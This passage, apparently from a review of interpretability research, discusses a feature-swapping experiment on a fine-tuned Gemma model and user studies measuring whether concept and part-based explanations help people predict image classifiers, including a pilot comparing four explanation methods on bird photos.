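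With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9 percent of answers, compared with 62.2 percent without a penalty. The model also solved about as many problems as before. But this is a lenient test of isolation, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the person's name, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. A harder test would be to change a number in the problem and check whether the answer changes correctly.

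The more direct measures show a much smaller benefit. The share of the original answer's words that reappeared in the same order after the swap was 77.3 percent with the strongest penalty and 76.3 percent without one, but only 73.0 and 74.6 percent with two intermediate penalties. A comparison of the features active in the two answers gave a similarly mixed result. So the penalty made the intended change more reliable, but there is only weak evidence that it left the other features unchanged. Some rewording would be harmless, and typing the new name into the problem would show how much an answer changes even without interference.

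An automatic description linked one of the swapped features to aquarium capacity or fish populations, which fitted the passages that activated it most. When the team put this feature in place of "Mike", the model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the problem. Someone relying on the description would have expected fish tanks, so the feature seems to cover the prefix "aqua" more broadly.

These results apply to the fine-tuned model, whose features the team deliberately pushed apart. The original Gemma may represent names differently.

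### Asking people to predict the model

Many user studies measure only whether a concept looks clear to people. FaCT's volunteers rated how interpretable concepts were, and participants in other studies picked the image that didn't belong. A concept can do well in both kinds of study even if the network never uses it. If people instead have to predict the network's output from an explanation, a clear but irrelevant concept should mislead them.

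Such studies are still rare. Tomczyk and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 1 percent of papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people, and Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that Q-SENN still needs experiments of this kind. In 2022, Kim, Meister and colleagues introduced HIVE, a framework for evaluating visual explanations with people. According to Norrenbrock and colleagues, HIVE evaluations revealed a gap between the similarities people perceive and those prototype networks compute. Hoffmann's team had also found this gap by altering photos.

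Ramaswamy's team studied scene classifiers and found that concept explanations helped people predict the output only slightly more often than plain example photos did. Tomczyk and colleagues ran a pilot study on CUB in which 33 participants saw explanations from four methods. For each photo, participants chose the true species from four candidates and predicted the model's choice. One of the methods, Grad-CAM, highlights important regions without dividing the photo into parts.

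| Explanation | Chose the true species (%) | Predicted the model's choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4 | 38.4 |
| ProtoViT | 39.4 | 46.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3 | 33.3 |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4 | 51.5 |

IsoPartFormer came first on both tasks, but only its advantage over PDiscoFormer was statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with 99 answers per method, or three per person. If so, IsoPartFormer led ProtoViT by 51 correct answers to 46 on the task of predicting the model. The models also differ in accuracy and in the errors they make, so some of the differences in score may come from the models and not from their explanations.

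People can also predict a model without understanding it. If the model is usually right and a participant recognises the bird, the correct species is a good guess whatever the explanation shows. The most informative photos are therefore those the model gets wrong, which seem to have made up about half of the photos in the pilot. With IsoPartFormer's explanations, participants chose the true species on 57.1 percent of the photos the model got right, which implies about 30 percent on those it got wrong, where guessing would give 25 percent. So even the explanations that made this model easiest to predict did little to help people find the right answer when the model was wrong.
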